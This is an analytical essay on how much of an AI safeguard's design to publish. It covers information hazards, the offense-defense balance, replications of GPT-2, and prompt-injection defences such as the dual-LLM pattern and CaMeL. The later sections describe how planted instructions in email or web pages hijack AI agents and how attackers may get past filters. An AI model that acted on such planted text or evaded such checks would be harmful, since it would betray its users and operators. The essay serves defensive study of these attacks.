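Much of the disagreement is about why ChatGPT became popular. If RLHF made it popular, then RLHF is partly responsible for the rush of investment that followed. RLHF's share is smaller if people came because the chat window was free and easy to use, or because the underlying model had improved. Nobody can rerun those years without RLHF to find out. Even people who agree on how much time was lost may disagree about whether an early start on harder safety problems was worth it.

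The worry that a safety design will also make models more capable applies less to a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents, since the filter doesn't improve the model itself. The filter could still have an indirect effect if it lets a company release a more capable model than it otherwise would. Leaving out the code for RLHF would probably have made little difference to a large laboratory, because the idea was the valuable part.

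### Hazardous ideas and hazardous data

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, gives a name to risks of this sort. An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He distinguishes two forms that matter particularly for conceptual-only releases:

- A **data hazard** comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon.
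- An **idea hazard** comes from a general idea, even without a detailed specification. The idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb may be all that a well-prepared developer needs, and merely showing that something is possible can encourage others to try.

A conceptual-only release publishes the ideas and withholds the data. This makes sense if the dangerous part is a threshold or a list of little-known methods, but it offers little protection if the general approach is dangerous, as it may be with censorship.

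Bostrom also describes an attention hazard, in which drawing attention to information increases risk even though the information is already public. An adversary has many ways to do harm and must work out which are worth trying. If defenders talk mainly about viruses, they suggest that viruses are a promising weapon. A safety report that ranks the threats its authors fear most could have the same effect, even if it contains no technical details. Trying to hide something can also draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. An attacker might likewise learn where to look from a conspicuous gap in a safety report, although a developer can reduce this risk by describing what it removed only in general terms.

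Bostrom's paper catalogues the hazards without trying to estimate how common or serious they are. He says the best response is often to do nothing, because the benefits of information may be much greater than the harms, and he warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests.

Bostrom is more definite about safety techniques in his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He writes that openness about them "seems unambiguously good", as long as sharing them doesn't also reveal much else, such as source code. One reason is that developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability. They soon notice when a model performs badly, but an unsafe model may give no sign until something goes wrong. Outsiders can correct this bias. They may also be more willing to work on safety, which benefits everyone, than on improving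 somebody else's product.

Bostrom's condition about not revealing much else comes from his concern about a race between developers. If everyone has the same algorithms and code, the leading developer has a smaller lead. Suppose it needs six more months to build and test a way of controlling its system. With rivals close behind, it may have to skip the work or let a less careful developer overtake it. It would face the same choice over a safety measure that made its system much slower. Bostrom therefore favours partial openness that lets outsiders contribute to safety without learning too much about the rest of the system. This advice is hard to apply to RLHF, which improves both control and usefulness.

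His verdict also doesn't settle the question of evasion or censorship. He uses "control" to mean getting an AI system to do what its designers intend, and he treats whether they intend something good as a separate, political problem. Ball and Hackemann object that better control gives bad designers more power.

### What determines who gains

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, governance researchers at Oxford, developed a more systematic way to weigh the effects in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They ask whether publishing research that people could misuse will increase or reduce the misuse. They set aside other benefits of publication, such as economic growth and faster science, so a finding that publication increases misuse doesn't by itself show that researchers shouldn't publish.

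Shevlane and Dafoe start with whether readers would have had the knowledge anyway. Attackers may discover it themselves or learn it from each other, and defenders may already know about the danger. Warning defenders helps when a weakness is one of many hidden ones, but is redundant when a technology has a single, obvious misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse, which researchers often give, that another team would soon have published the same thing, because every team could use it. They think researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. By that standard, the claim that others would have developed RLHF anyway is a weak reason to publish it.

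A publication also helps only readers who can absorb and apply it. An attacker who never reads research papers gains nothing directly from one. Publications also vary in what Shevlane and Dafoe call sufficiency. Some contain everything needed to do harm, while others are useful only to people with money and further knowledge. For example, a reader of Anthropic's 2025 classifier paper who wants to build a working filter still needs a suitable model, many training examples and the computing power to use them.

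For safety designs, the most important factor is probably how easily defensive knowledge converts into offensive knowledge. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a detection system whose design helps people avoid detection. Offensive knowledge can be hard to convert into defensive knowledge. For example, the blueprint of a centrifuge for enriching uranium doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. The details of a single safeguard can also differ in how much they help each side. A classifier's exact threshold mostly helps attackers, because another developer's classifier will produce different scores. An explanation of why two separate classifiers worked worse than one would help that developer far more. A publisher can therefore leave out the details that mostly help attackers, instead of withholding everything below a certain level of detail.

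A defender may understand a weakness but be unable to repair it. The benefit of publication depends on how many more people start looking for a solution, whether a superficial change would be enough, and whether an attack can be detected or would simply overwhelm any defence. Defenders then have to install the solution wherever the weakness exists. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the locks of buildings where one master key opens every door. He knew of no simple and completely effective remedy short of giving up master keys, and owners all over the world would have had to change their locks by hand. The owner of a website can fix its code for every visitor at once. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can do much the same, but a company that has released a model for download can't make users install an improved filter.

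### The Goldilocks zone

These factors imply that publication makes the most difference to people of middling ability, because the least capable can't use the knowledge and the most capable would have found it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range the Goldilocks zone.

The zone depends on what the publication contains. A discovery that only a handful of scientists could have made extends the zone upwards to very capable readers, because it is new to almost everyone. A ready-made program that exploits a software flaw extends it downwards to people with hardly any skill. A single AI paper can have several zones. The scientific insight helps strong teams that narrowly missed it, the code helps weaker teams that couldn't have written it, and the trained model helps people who couldn't have paid for the training.

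Leaving out the code makes a publication harder to use for both attackers and defenders with little skill, and skill has little to do with good intentions. A well-funded criminal group may be able to write the missing code when a small company trying to protect its customers can't. Shevlane and Dafoe write that a publication without code often leads others to produce tools that make it easier to apply, so the protection may not last.

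The same reasoning applies to Ball and Hackemann's concern. They point out that states can pay for computing power and recruit top talent, which suggests that the most powerful censors are above the zone and need little help from published research. Smaller states with fewer experts may gain more. Ball and Hackemann mention reports of government efforts to shape chatbots in countries including Vietnam, Thailand, Belarus and Iran.

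### A worked comparison

This example uses invented numbers to show how the factors combine. Suppose a developer has designed a new filter and can publish nothing, only the concept, or everything. The table counts only groups that would not otherwise have the knowledge. One unit is a fixed amount of harm that an attacker causes or a defender prevents.

| Invented group | Number of groups | Share able to use the concept | Share able to use a full release | Units per group |
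|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 4 | 50% | 100% | 5 caused |
| Unskilled attackers | 100 | 2% | 60% | 1 caused |
| Large developers | 5 | 80% | 100% | 7 prevented |
| Small developers | 50 | 4% | 60% | 1 prevented |

Suppose also that only 80% of the protection that developers could build actually reaches users, because some fixes fail and some people never install them. The net value of a release is then:

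$$V = f\sum_{\text{defenders}} n\,a\,u \;-\; \sum_{\text{attackers}} n\,a\,u$$

Here *n* is the number of groups, *a* is the share able to use the release, *u* is the number of units per group and *f* is the share of the protection that reaches users.

With the concept alone, attackers cause 10 + 2 = 12 units of extra harm. Defenders could prevent 28 + 2 = 30, of which 80% is 24, so the release is worth +12. A full release lets attackers cause 20 + 60 = 80 units, while defenders prevent 80% of 35 + 30, or 52. That comes to −28. Publishing nothing is worth 0 by definition, so the conceptual release is the best choice. Changing one assumption at a time gives different answers:

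| Invented case | No release | Conceptual release | Full release | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 0 | +12 | −28 | Conceptual |
| Only 30% of the protection reaches users | 0 | −3 | −60.5 | None |
| Four times as many small developers | 0 | +16.8 | +44 | Full |
| Unskilled groups can rebuild the missing code | 0 | −23.6 | −28 | None |

The choice between a conceptual release and no release depends on *f*, the share of the protection that reaches users. If *f* is below 40%, attackers gain more than defenders and the developer should publish nothing. A conceptual release therefore looks better for a safeguard that companies can update on their own servers than for one that thousands of people must install.

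The choice between a conceptual and a full release depends mainly on unskilled attackers and defenders. Withholding the code stops most unskilled attackers, but it also prevents small developers from protecting their users, and if there are enough of these developers, the loss is greater than the gain. If unskilled readers can use the concept as easily as a full release, perhaps because AI tools write the missing code for them, withholding the code achieves almost nothing.

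Most of the harm from the conceptual release comes from the four skilled groups of attackers. If they already had the knowledge, the harm would fall from 12 units to 2. Knowing who its attackers are therefore lets a developer decide with much more confidence.

Real developers will rarely know these quantities well, which is a reason to begin with the smaller release. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a review by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, points out that a developer can publish withheld work later but can't take back what it has published. Defenders go without help while the developer waits, however. The review also notes that indiscriminate publication favours the least careful AI developers, who can copy others' advances but not their precautions.

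### Why software may be a poor guide

The dispute that prompted Shevlane and Dafoe's paper began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2. OpenAI held back the largest version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called its staged release "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security for telling a software company about a flaw before telling the public. Critics of the plan also used lessons from computer security to argue that OpenAI should publish everything at once.

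Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, so that researchers could study the threat. They published the code, gave the larger trained model to researchers who asked by email, and released it to everyone several months later. They reasoned that malicious people could easily build their own model and that defenders needed to know what they faced. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, at first criticised OpenAI, arguing that such models weren't dangerous. When his own team published one, he acknowledged the dangers but argued that they made openness more important, because researchers needed the tools to guard against misuse.

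Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own replication of GPT-2 to show that partial publication was futile. Gokaslan pointed out that software researchers often delay publication by only about a month, while OpenAI was waiting several months. The replication is good evidence that withholding a trained model delays others only briefly once the method is public. It doesn't show that publishing the method was harmless, because, as Shevlane and Dafoe note, many people who can recreate a model from a paper could never have come up with the ideas in it.

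Their broader objection is that software flaws are unusually easy to repair. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Attackers are also quite likely to find such flaws by themselves. AI misuse, by contrast, often exploits ordinary social habits, which nobody can patch. In one case, criminals used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive over the phone. People recognise each other by voice, and telling everyone to stop relying on it would be disruptive even if it worked.

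Automatic detection is only a partial defense. Grover's developers found that attackers could use a detector to make fake text harder to spot, unless the detector was also trained on such text. Checking telephone calls for artificial voices might require surveillance and a lot of computing power, and produce many false alarms. Defenders as large as Facebook probably have enough researchers to discover what they need without the publication. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant share of cases, and more often than publication does in computer security.

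This conclusion is about research that people can misuse directly, such as a better text generator, and it applies less well to safeguard designs. A filter on a company's own servers is software, and the company can change it without needing people to change their behaviour, such as by no longer trusting voices. Anthropic's quickest repairs to its classifiers often take only days, which is fast even for ordinary software. But the comparison with software holds only partly, because retraining a filter against one kind of attack doesn't remove the weakness as completely as a patch does.

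More recent work on release decisions focuses on models that anyone can download. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes releasing them in tiers, based on how safe their developers have shown them to be and how risky the circumstances are. It describes downloadable models catching up with closed ones within a few months, so secrecy would protect people only briefly. It also warns that openness can undermine safety where nobody can monitor misuse and respond to it. In the worked comparison, that would mean a low *f*, and when *f* is low, even a conceptual release does more harm than good.

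## How easily a description becomes a working system

The case for withholding code depends on how many readers could write it themselves. If most could, leaving it out would hardly hinder attackers or defenders. One of the best-known studies of this question, which is about physical equipment, found that even specialists struggled to build a device from a written description.

### A laser nobody built from the literature

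In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure when nobody else had got much past half that pressure. The equipment was not especially expensive, at £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simplest version before could build another in a few days. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Collins (1974) studied how other laboratories learned to make one. He interviewed people at seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and at five in North America.

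Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with internal reports, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or phoned a laboratory that already had a working laser, or had taken on someone from one. In his 1985 book *Changing Order*, quoted on the web page *Collins*, he added that nobody had succeeded by learning from a middleman either.

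Some of the gaps in the literature were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what you publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it", because otherwise readers would know as much as you do. Those articles were effectively conceptual-only releases, motivated by competition.

Other gaps existed because the builders themselves didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A laboratory that tried to follow the equations found the electrodes impossible to make. Another filed its electrodes roughly to shape and a third used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. But the success of one laser depended on an electrical property of its transformer that people had thought insignificant.

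Tacit knowledge is know-how that people don't write down, and perhaps couldn't. It ought to favour defenders, because a developer can explain things to another developer's engineers and refuse to talk to criminals. But it protects a design only from readers who need the explanation. A British and a French laboratory built the more advanced version of the laser no more than six months after the Canadians. Software also has less room for surprises like the banister rail, because a program runs the same way on any suitable computer.

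### Patent law's test of a description

Patent law gives inventors a temporary monopoly in return for explaining their inventions. A US patent must contain an enabling disclosure, a description full enough for someone skilled in the field to make and use the invention without undue experimentation. In *In re Wands* (1988), the federal appeals court for patent cases listed factors for deciding whether experimentation is undue, including how much guidance the patent gives, whether it has working examples, how predictable the field is and how skilled its practitioners are. The early articles about the TEA laser would probably have failed this test.

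The same court required less detail for software. In *Fonar v. General Electric* (1997), a case about medical scanners, it reasoned that an inventor can normally describe what a program does without including the code, because a skilled programmer can write the code without undue experimentation. The court was applying a related rule, that inventors must disclose the best version they know of, but its reasoning resembles the argument that withholding code is not worth the trouble.

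An enabling disclosure has to let readers build something that works, but not necessarily a copy of the inventor's own machine. Anthropic's January 2025 classifier paper might therefore be enabling for classifiers of the type it describes. The test also depends on the reader's skill, so a description that once had too little detail could become enabling when readers have better tools.

### Rebuilding GPT-2

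Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, the two Brown University students who copied GPT-2 in 2019, had never worked on language models before. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, put the cost of training at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. They adapted the published code of Grover, the fake-news model, and kept most of its settings. Their model achieved similar perplexity to OpenAI's on most of the datasets they tried. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.)

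The students had less success recovering OpenAI's training data. OpenAI had collected web pages that Reddit users linked to, but said little about how it cleaned them and didn't answer the students' questions. The students decided to throw out texts shorter than 128 tokens. They later examined a sample of the original data and found texts as short as 40 tokens and none longer than 1,024, but guessing wrong had made little difference to the results.

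Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, separately tried to replicate GPT-2 that year. Writing as ConnorJL in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he estimated that the work took him about 200 hours and cost €600–800, on top of computing that Google donated. He lists details he had to guess because OpenAI's paper left them out, such as how the learning rate changed during training and how to join separate texts. He doesn't give test scores for the full-sized model, so his post shows that a beginner could train a model of that size, but not that it performed as well as OpenAI's.

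Both projects drew on more than the paper. OpenAI had already released smaller versions of GPT-2, and the Brown students also had Grover's code. Withholding code or a trained model protects less when a lot of similar work is already available.

Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports that the students' substitute for OpenAI's dataset became the most downloaded of 20,000 datasets on the Hugging Face website, with about 1.2 million downloads in February 2023. Gokaslan thinks it became a standard because OpenAI never released the original. The substitute was good enough for people who needed training data, although OpenAI's exact choices stayed private.

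### What a delay is worth

Even if attackers can eventually work out what a publisher left out, the delay may give defenders time to prepare. There is some data on this from software security. In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) compared attacks on software flaws that researchers announced to everyone at once with attacks on flaws that they first reported privately to software or security companies. The data consisted of 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms, according to their summary on an LSE blog, *Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?* (2016). The alerts date from 2006 and 2007, according to a course summary by Siddharth Bhattacharya.

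Under full disclosure, attacks began sooner, spread faster and reached more of the firms than under private reporting. The effect was larger when researchers were reporting many flaws, perhaps because attackers took advantage of overworked security staff. But the total number of attacks was about the same under both policies, because attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner. Mitra and Ransbotham infer that full disclosure made defenders install countermeasures faster, and that attackers gave up once their methods stopped working. They don't conclude that private reporting is better.

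The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of detail, because public and private reports also differ in who hears about a flaw and when. Researchers may also have chosen full disclosure for different kinds of flaw than for private reporting. The results best support the conclusion that early information leads to earlier attacks, and that the harm then depends on how quickly defenders respond.

If customers have downloaded a filter that the company can't update, attacks may start early without also ending early. Ransbotham and Mitra also warn that poorer and less sophisticated groups may suffer more from decisions about disclosure. For example, a firm with no security staff gains little from an early warning.

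### AI agents as readers

AI agents, which write and run code with little supervision, could supply much of the skill that readers lack. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving agents 20 recent machine-learning papers and asking them to reproduce the results without seeing the original code. It divided the work into 8,316 small requirements, drawn up with the papers' authors. The best agent in the main experiment, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21%. On three of the papers, people with doctoral training in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts at each paper, while OpenAI's o1 model scored 26.6%.

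The agents had slightly more than the published text to work from, because Starace and colleagues added clarifications from the authors where the papers were unclear. Writing the code was easier than getting the right results from it. o1 scored 43.4% when they graded only the code and didn't run it. By the end of the year, the agent system in *DeepCode* (2025) had overtaken doctoral students on this easier kind of test, where the students' best attempts scored 72.4%.

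Smaller models can have this ability too. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Hughes (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to direct coding agents, and it did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at replicating papers it had not been trained on. Hughes notes that replication usually exposes details the original paper left vague, so the agent has to form and test hypotheses much as a researcher would.

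In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring how much missing material hinders a reader. They sorted 100 machine-learning papers by what their authors had released and picked one result from each for agents to reproduce. The best agent reproduced 41% of the results when it had the code, the data and the trained model. It reproduced 27% without the trained model and 15% without the code.

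Those groups contain different papers, and the ones without code may be harder to reproduce for other reasons. The four models tested were also not the strongest available, so stronger agents would probably do better in all three groups. Still, every agent did worst without code. Human experts can do much better than 15%. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a long-running effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers (about 64%) without the original code.

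Their agents often gave up early. Failed attempts used an average of 29% of the available computing time. The most common mistake, made in 63 of 400 attempts, was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the numbers in the paper. Developers may well be able to train agents to persist longer and check their work.

Outside machine learning, even a very strong model seldom reproduces a paper in full. In *PAPERBENCHX*, Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026) set agents 93 reproduction tasks from fields such as antenna design, chemistry and robotics, and gave them the paper, a specification and the necessary scientific software. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 59%, but it passed the 90% mark that counted as full reproduction on only 13 tasks. No agent passed it on 71 of the 93. GPT-6 Astra scored 73% for building the models and 53% for showing that the results supported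 the paper's claim. Wu and colleagues point out that a simulation can run and produce plausible numbers while representing the wrong physical system.

A small company that rebuilds a safeguard could have the same problem. Its filter might run, block the obvious requests and miss the dangerous ones, and nobody would notice until someone got past it. Someone rebuilding an attack tool usually finds out sooner whether it works.

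### Checking against an original

Agents do much better when they can compare their work with the original. 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* reports that by October 2026 hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs. This used to take teams of volunteers years. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains that the work suits AI agents because software can automatically check the result against the original game. An agent can keep trying until the two match, even if it doesn't understand why its earlier attempts failed.

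MirrorCode, a test by METR and the research group Epoch AI, makes this harder by hiding the original's code. The agent can run the original program and has to write a new one that produces exactly the same output. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks. It rebuilt one biology toolkit of roughly 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251, which the researchers estimated would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. None of the models rebuilt the largest programs. The originals were open source, so the models may have seen some of the code in training, although early checks suggested that memorization didn't explain most of the results.

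A rebuilt part can also be better than the original. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Berkeley test called FrontierCS 2, whose creators deleted the most important code from 48 computer science projects. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote replacements that beat the researchers' own code in 28 of them. The model had far more to work with than the reader of a paper, because the remaining code showed what the missing part had to do.

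A rewritten program can match the original and still be wrong. In a set of case studies covered by The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software*, a rewritten version of STAR, a program for analysing genetic data, agreed with the original on more than 99.8% of test reads, but the agents in these projects still couldn't reliably judge whether their work was scientifically correct. Agents have even more trouble when they have no original to match. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, researchers gave agents the main questions of two unpublished papers and six days to answer them, and the papers' authors rejected both results.

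A conceptual-only release gives builders less to check their version against than a finished game does. It may include test results, such as refusal rates, which they can try to match. If the safeguard is part of a public service, anyone can also see how it responds to requests, though the operator can limit how often they try. A company that wants a filter for its own product has no original to compare it with, because the filter has to suit that company's users.

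### What no description implies

The evidence mostly suggests that a capable reader can write generic code from a description but can't recover the choices specific to one deployment. The Brown students could build a model much like GPT-2, but they couldn't work out how OpenAI had filtered its data. More time wouldn't have helped, because many different filters fit the same description.

Aaper can explain how to set a classifier's threshold without revealing what threshold a particular company will end up with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies each build a filter from the same paper, whose method is to choose the lowest threshold that blocks no more than 0.5% of harmless conversations. One trains on chemistry questions from students and ends up with a threshold of 0.62. The other trains on questions from industrial customers and ends up with 0.81. Both have followed the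 paper correctly, but neither could deduce the other's threshold from it.

| Withheld part | What a reader can recover from the description | What a rebuilder does instead |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Often a working equivalent, with enough skill or a capable agent | Writes new code for the same job |
| Training data | The method of making it, if published | Makes or collects a substitute |
| Threshold | The method of choosing it, if published | Measures a new one for its own classifier |
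| Rule set | The general subjects, but not the exact boundaries | Decides for itself what to forbid |

The distinction is less sharp for rule sets. Much of what a filter forbids may be predictable from laws and public lists of dangerous materials, just as public documents described every hazard then in SecureDNA's database. The exact boundaries and any little-known entries are harder to guess. Better AI agents may also make it faster to infer thresholds and rules from a deployed system's behaviour, but leaving more out of the written description wouldn't prevent that.

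How much missing code hinders attackers depends on what they want. For a government that wants a censorship tool and would write its own rules, missing code becomes less of an obstacle as agents improve. For someone trying to get past a particular company's filter, the choices that company made in building it are more useful, because a filter rebuilt from the published design would have different boundaries. The tests of AI agents don't show how closely two such filters would agree.

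Under-resourced defenders gain the most from agents that can write code, because they often can't afford engineers. In the terms that Shevlane and Dafoe use, such agents extend the Goldilocks zone downwards to people with less skill. They extend it for attackers too. The invented figures in the previous section's worked comparison can show which effect is larger. Let *r* be the share of the difference between a conceptual release and a full one that AI tools make up for unskilled attackers and small developers. With *r* = 0 they can do no more with the concept than before, and with *r* = 1 they can do as much as if they had the code. Under the starting assumptions, the value of a conceptual release is:

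$$V(r) = 0.8\,(30 + 28r) - (12 + 58r) = 12 - 35.6r$$

The release stops being worthwhile when *r* passes about 0.34, so even imperfect tools can change the answer. But with four times as many small developers, the value is 16.8 + 31.6*r*, which rises as the tools improve.

Many small defenders lack both the code and the specialist knowledge of chemistry or biology they may need to decide what a filter should forbid. An agent can write the software from a paper like Anthropic's, but a company without a chemist would have trouble judging whether the filter's rules were any good. The sample rule set for chemical weapons that Anthropic printed in January 2025 may be more useful to that company than the missing code, and so might a set of questions for testing its filter.

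## What other builders gain from a published design

Engineers who could rebuild a safeguard from its description may not need it or may never hear of it. Finding out whether published concepts help defenders in practice therefore requires tracing who built something from particular designs. One of the clearest examples in AI begins with a blog post.

### Willison's two models

An AI agent that manages someone's email has to read messages from strangers, and any of them can contain text that looks like an instruction. Prompt injection attacks use such text to make an agent do something its user never asked for. The software developer Simon Willison suggested a defence in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), though he had no product to offer. He thought nobody had found a reliable way to make a model ignore planted instructions, so he asked what people could safely build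 with models that attackers would sometimes fool.

Willison's answer was to split the assistant into two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, such as sending email, but never receives text from outside. A quarantined model reads the outside text but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes things between them. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model has the controller fetch the message and store it under a label such as VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1, which the quarantined model writes and the controller stores as VAR2. Finally, the privileged model has the controller display VAR2, without having received the text of the email or the summary. Willison allowed one exception, which lets the privileged model receive answers that the controller can check, such as a choice from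 a fixed list of categories.

He called his own solution "pretty bad". It would be complicated to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that let outside text reach the privileged model would waste the rest of the effort. It also depended on users never pasting in untrusted text themselves.

### CaMeL

Two years later, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich took up the idea in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). They credited Willison and pointed out a gap in his design. The quarantined model can't choose the agent's actions, but it can still supply false information for an action the user requested. Willison wrote in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that the flaw was new to him.

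Their system, CaMeL, keeps the two models and adds a way of tracking information. The privileged model writes its whole plan in advance as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and gives every value tags, called capabilities, that record where it came from and who may read it. If the program takes Bob's address from an email, the interpreter marks the address as untrusted because the email was. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. It might send the message if Bob's address is on a trusted list, and otherwise ask the user first.

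Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and messaging software, with planted attacks. In the revised paper, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Debenedetti and colleagues don't consider the problem solved, because someone has to write and maintain the policies, and users who must approve too many actions may start approving them without reading.

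Other researchers' measurements of how much CaMeL reduces an agent's task performance vary widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reports a run in which none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the rival. That result may understate CaMeL's performance, because SecureClaw's developers had to adapt CaMeL's code to their own test set-up and had an interest in the comparison.

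CaMeL's privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before any output exists, so it needs to know the format in advance. An ordinary agent can usually do without this information because it can look at the output first. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that CaMeL performed reasonably only after they added the output format to every tool's description. Someone who rebuilt CaMeL from the general idea could easily miss this step and conclude that the design was worse than it is.

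Peters-Gill and colleagues studied groups of agents in which one delegates work to others. Across five models, CaMeL reduced the share of successful attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of that improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the test even without CaMeL, although the researchers warn that attacks tailored to that model might do better. They also found that protecting each agent separately doesn't guarantee that the group is safe, because untrusted text can lose its label when one agent passes it to another. No attack succeeded when such text had a separate channel.

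CaMeL lowered the success rate on 112 industrial maintenance and monitoring tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The separate channel lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two. The design therefore seems to reduce success less as models get better at writing plans, so a builder who rejected it in 2025 might reasonably try it again.

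CaMeL is harder to apply to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Such an agent normally looks again after every step, but CaMeL's planner must not see the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner plan branches in advance for everything that might appear, such as a cookie banner or a login page. Their plans averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches on AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. Misleading content on the screen could still influence which branch it followed. Foerster and colleagues write that making the design useful took as much engineering as earlier teams had put into whole agent frameworks.

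### What the blog post contributed

CaMeL's developers got no code from Willison and hardly needed any, since the controller he described is fairly simple software. They had to add the interpreter, the tags and the policies, but they could draw on older research for these. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, traces CaMeL's tracking of information to computer security research from the 1970s and 1980s. Researchers who knew that work might well have separated the two models without reading Willison, so his post may have saved the developers less time than the credit they gave him suggests.

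The CaMeL team published research code, so CaMeL was not a conceptual-only release. *SecureClaw* used that code for its comparison. People who worked on CaMeL also took part in much of the later research. Ilia Shumailov co-wrote the studies of groups of agents and of computer use, and Florian Tramèr co-wrote the second. The builders of the TEA laser had likewise depended on people who already had a working one. A description was enough to start this line of research, but code and experienced people helped continue it.

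Google later used part of the idea in its Chrome browser. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a separate model that checks each action an agent proposes and can veto it. This checker receives only a summary of the action, never the web page, and Parker says the two-model pattern and CaMeL partly inspired it. Unlike Willison's privileged model, Chrome's planning model reads web pages, so Chrome also relies on other protections, including limits on which sites the agent can use and requests for the user's approval. According to Google Cloud, the checker is part of Chrome's auto browse feature, so it has reached a product. However, Google also developed CaMeL, so Chrome's engineers could ask colleagues for help.

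Archestra, which makes software for running AI agents, is an example from outside Google. Archestra says its developers turned to the two-model pattern after trying the existing defences. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) proposed changes to make CaMeL practical for companies, such as stricter checks on irreversible actions than on reading a calendar. But they cite a paper on a different subject as their source for CaMeL, and they support several of their figures only with internal tests. Their paper is evidence that people are interested in the design, but not that anyone uses it.

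### Patterns for narrower agents

Builders who don't want all of CaMeL can choose a simpler design based on the same principle. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six such designs in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They argue that a general-purpose agent built on today's kind of language model is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so a builder should limit what the agent can do. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

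| Pattern | How the agent works | What the builder gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Any response to what an action returns |
| Plan, then execute | Fixes its list of actions before reading outside data | Changes of plan along the way |
| Map-reduce | Gives each document to a separate model without tools, then combines the checked answers | Answers too free in form to check |
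| Two models | Handles outside text only through labels | Direct reading by the model that plans |
| Code, then execute | Writes a complete program first, as CaMeL does | Steps that nobody could foresee |
| Context minimisation | Deletes the user's request before composing the reply | Details of the earlier conversation |

An assistant might search a folder for this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. With map-reduce, a separate model looks at each file and may answer only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. At worst, a malicious file is mistaken for an invoice and included in the email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work through ten such applications, including a customer service chatbot, a tool for screening job applicants and a software engineering agent. They consider the two-model pattern suitable for five of the ten.

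These are design exercises, so they help a builder choose a pattern but don't show how well it will perform. That may still be the more useful kind of help for a small company. A competent programmer can write an action selector in an afternoon but may not realise that it would be enough for a chatbot that only looks up orders and links to settings pages. A plain description of each pattern contains nearly everything of value, because the patterns work by removing an agent's powers. Knowing that an agent can't send email is of little use to an attacker.

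### Rebuilding Anthropic's classifiers

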